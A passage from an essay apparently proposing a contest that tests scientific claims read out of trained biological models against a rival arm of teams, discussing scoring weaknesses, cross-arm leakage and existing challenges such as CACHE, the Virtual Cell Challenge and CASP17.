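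The pressure towards easy claims is harder to remove. The proposed score rewards claims that surprise the baseline program, so a fact that is in the literature but not in the program's data would count as surprising. The rival arm reduces this problem because its teams can read the same literature. If they find the same easy claims, the readout arm gains no advantage from them. The contest would also exclude claims that nobody can test within a year, such as those about what causes a slow disease, and these may include some of the most valuable readouts.

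Finally, the arms might not stay separate, because teams in the rival arm could train a copy of the network on its predictions and then look inside the copy. Organisers could require logs or run that arm's analyses on their own computers, but a determined team could probably get round either safeguard.

The large contests haven't announced a category for claims read out of models. The CACHE challenges in progress in August 2026 asked for molecules, the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge asked for predictions of gene activity, and CASP17 asked mainly for structures. Smaller groups may be planning such a category. The Virtual Cell Challenge would be the easiest place to add one, because its hidden measurements could test claims about individual genes without new experiments.
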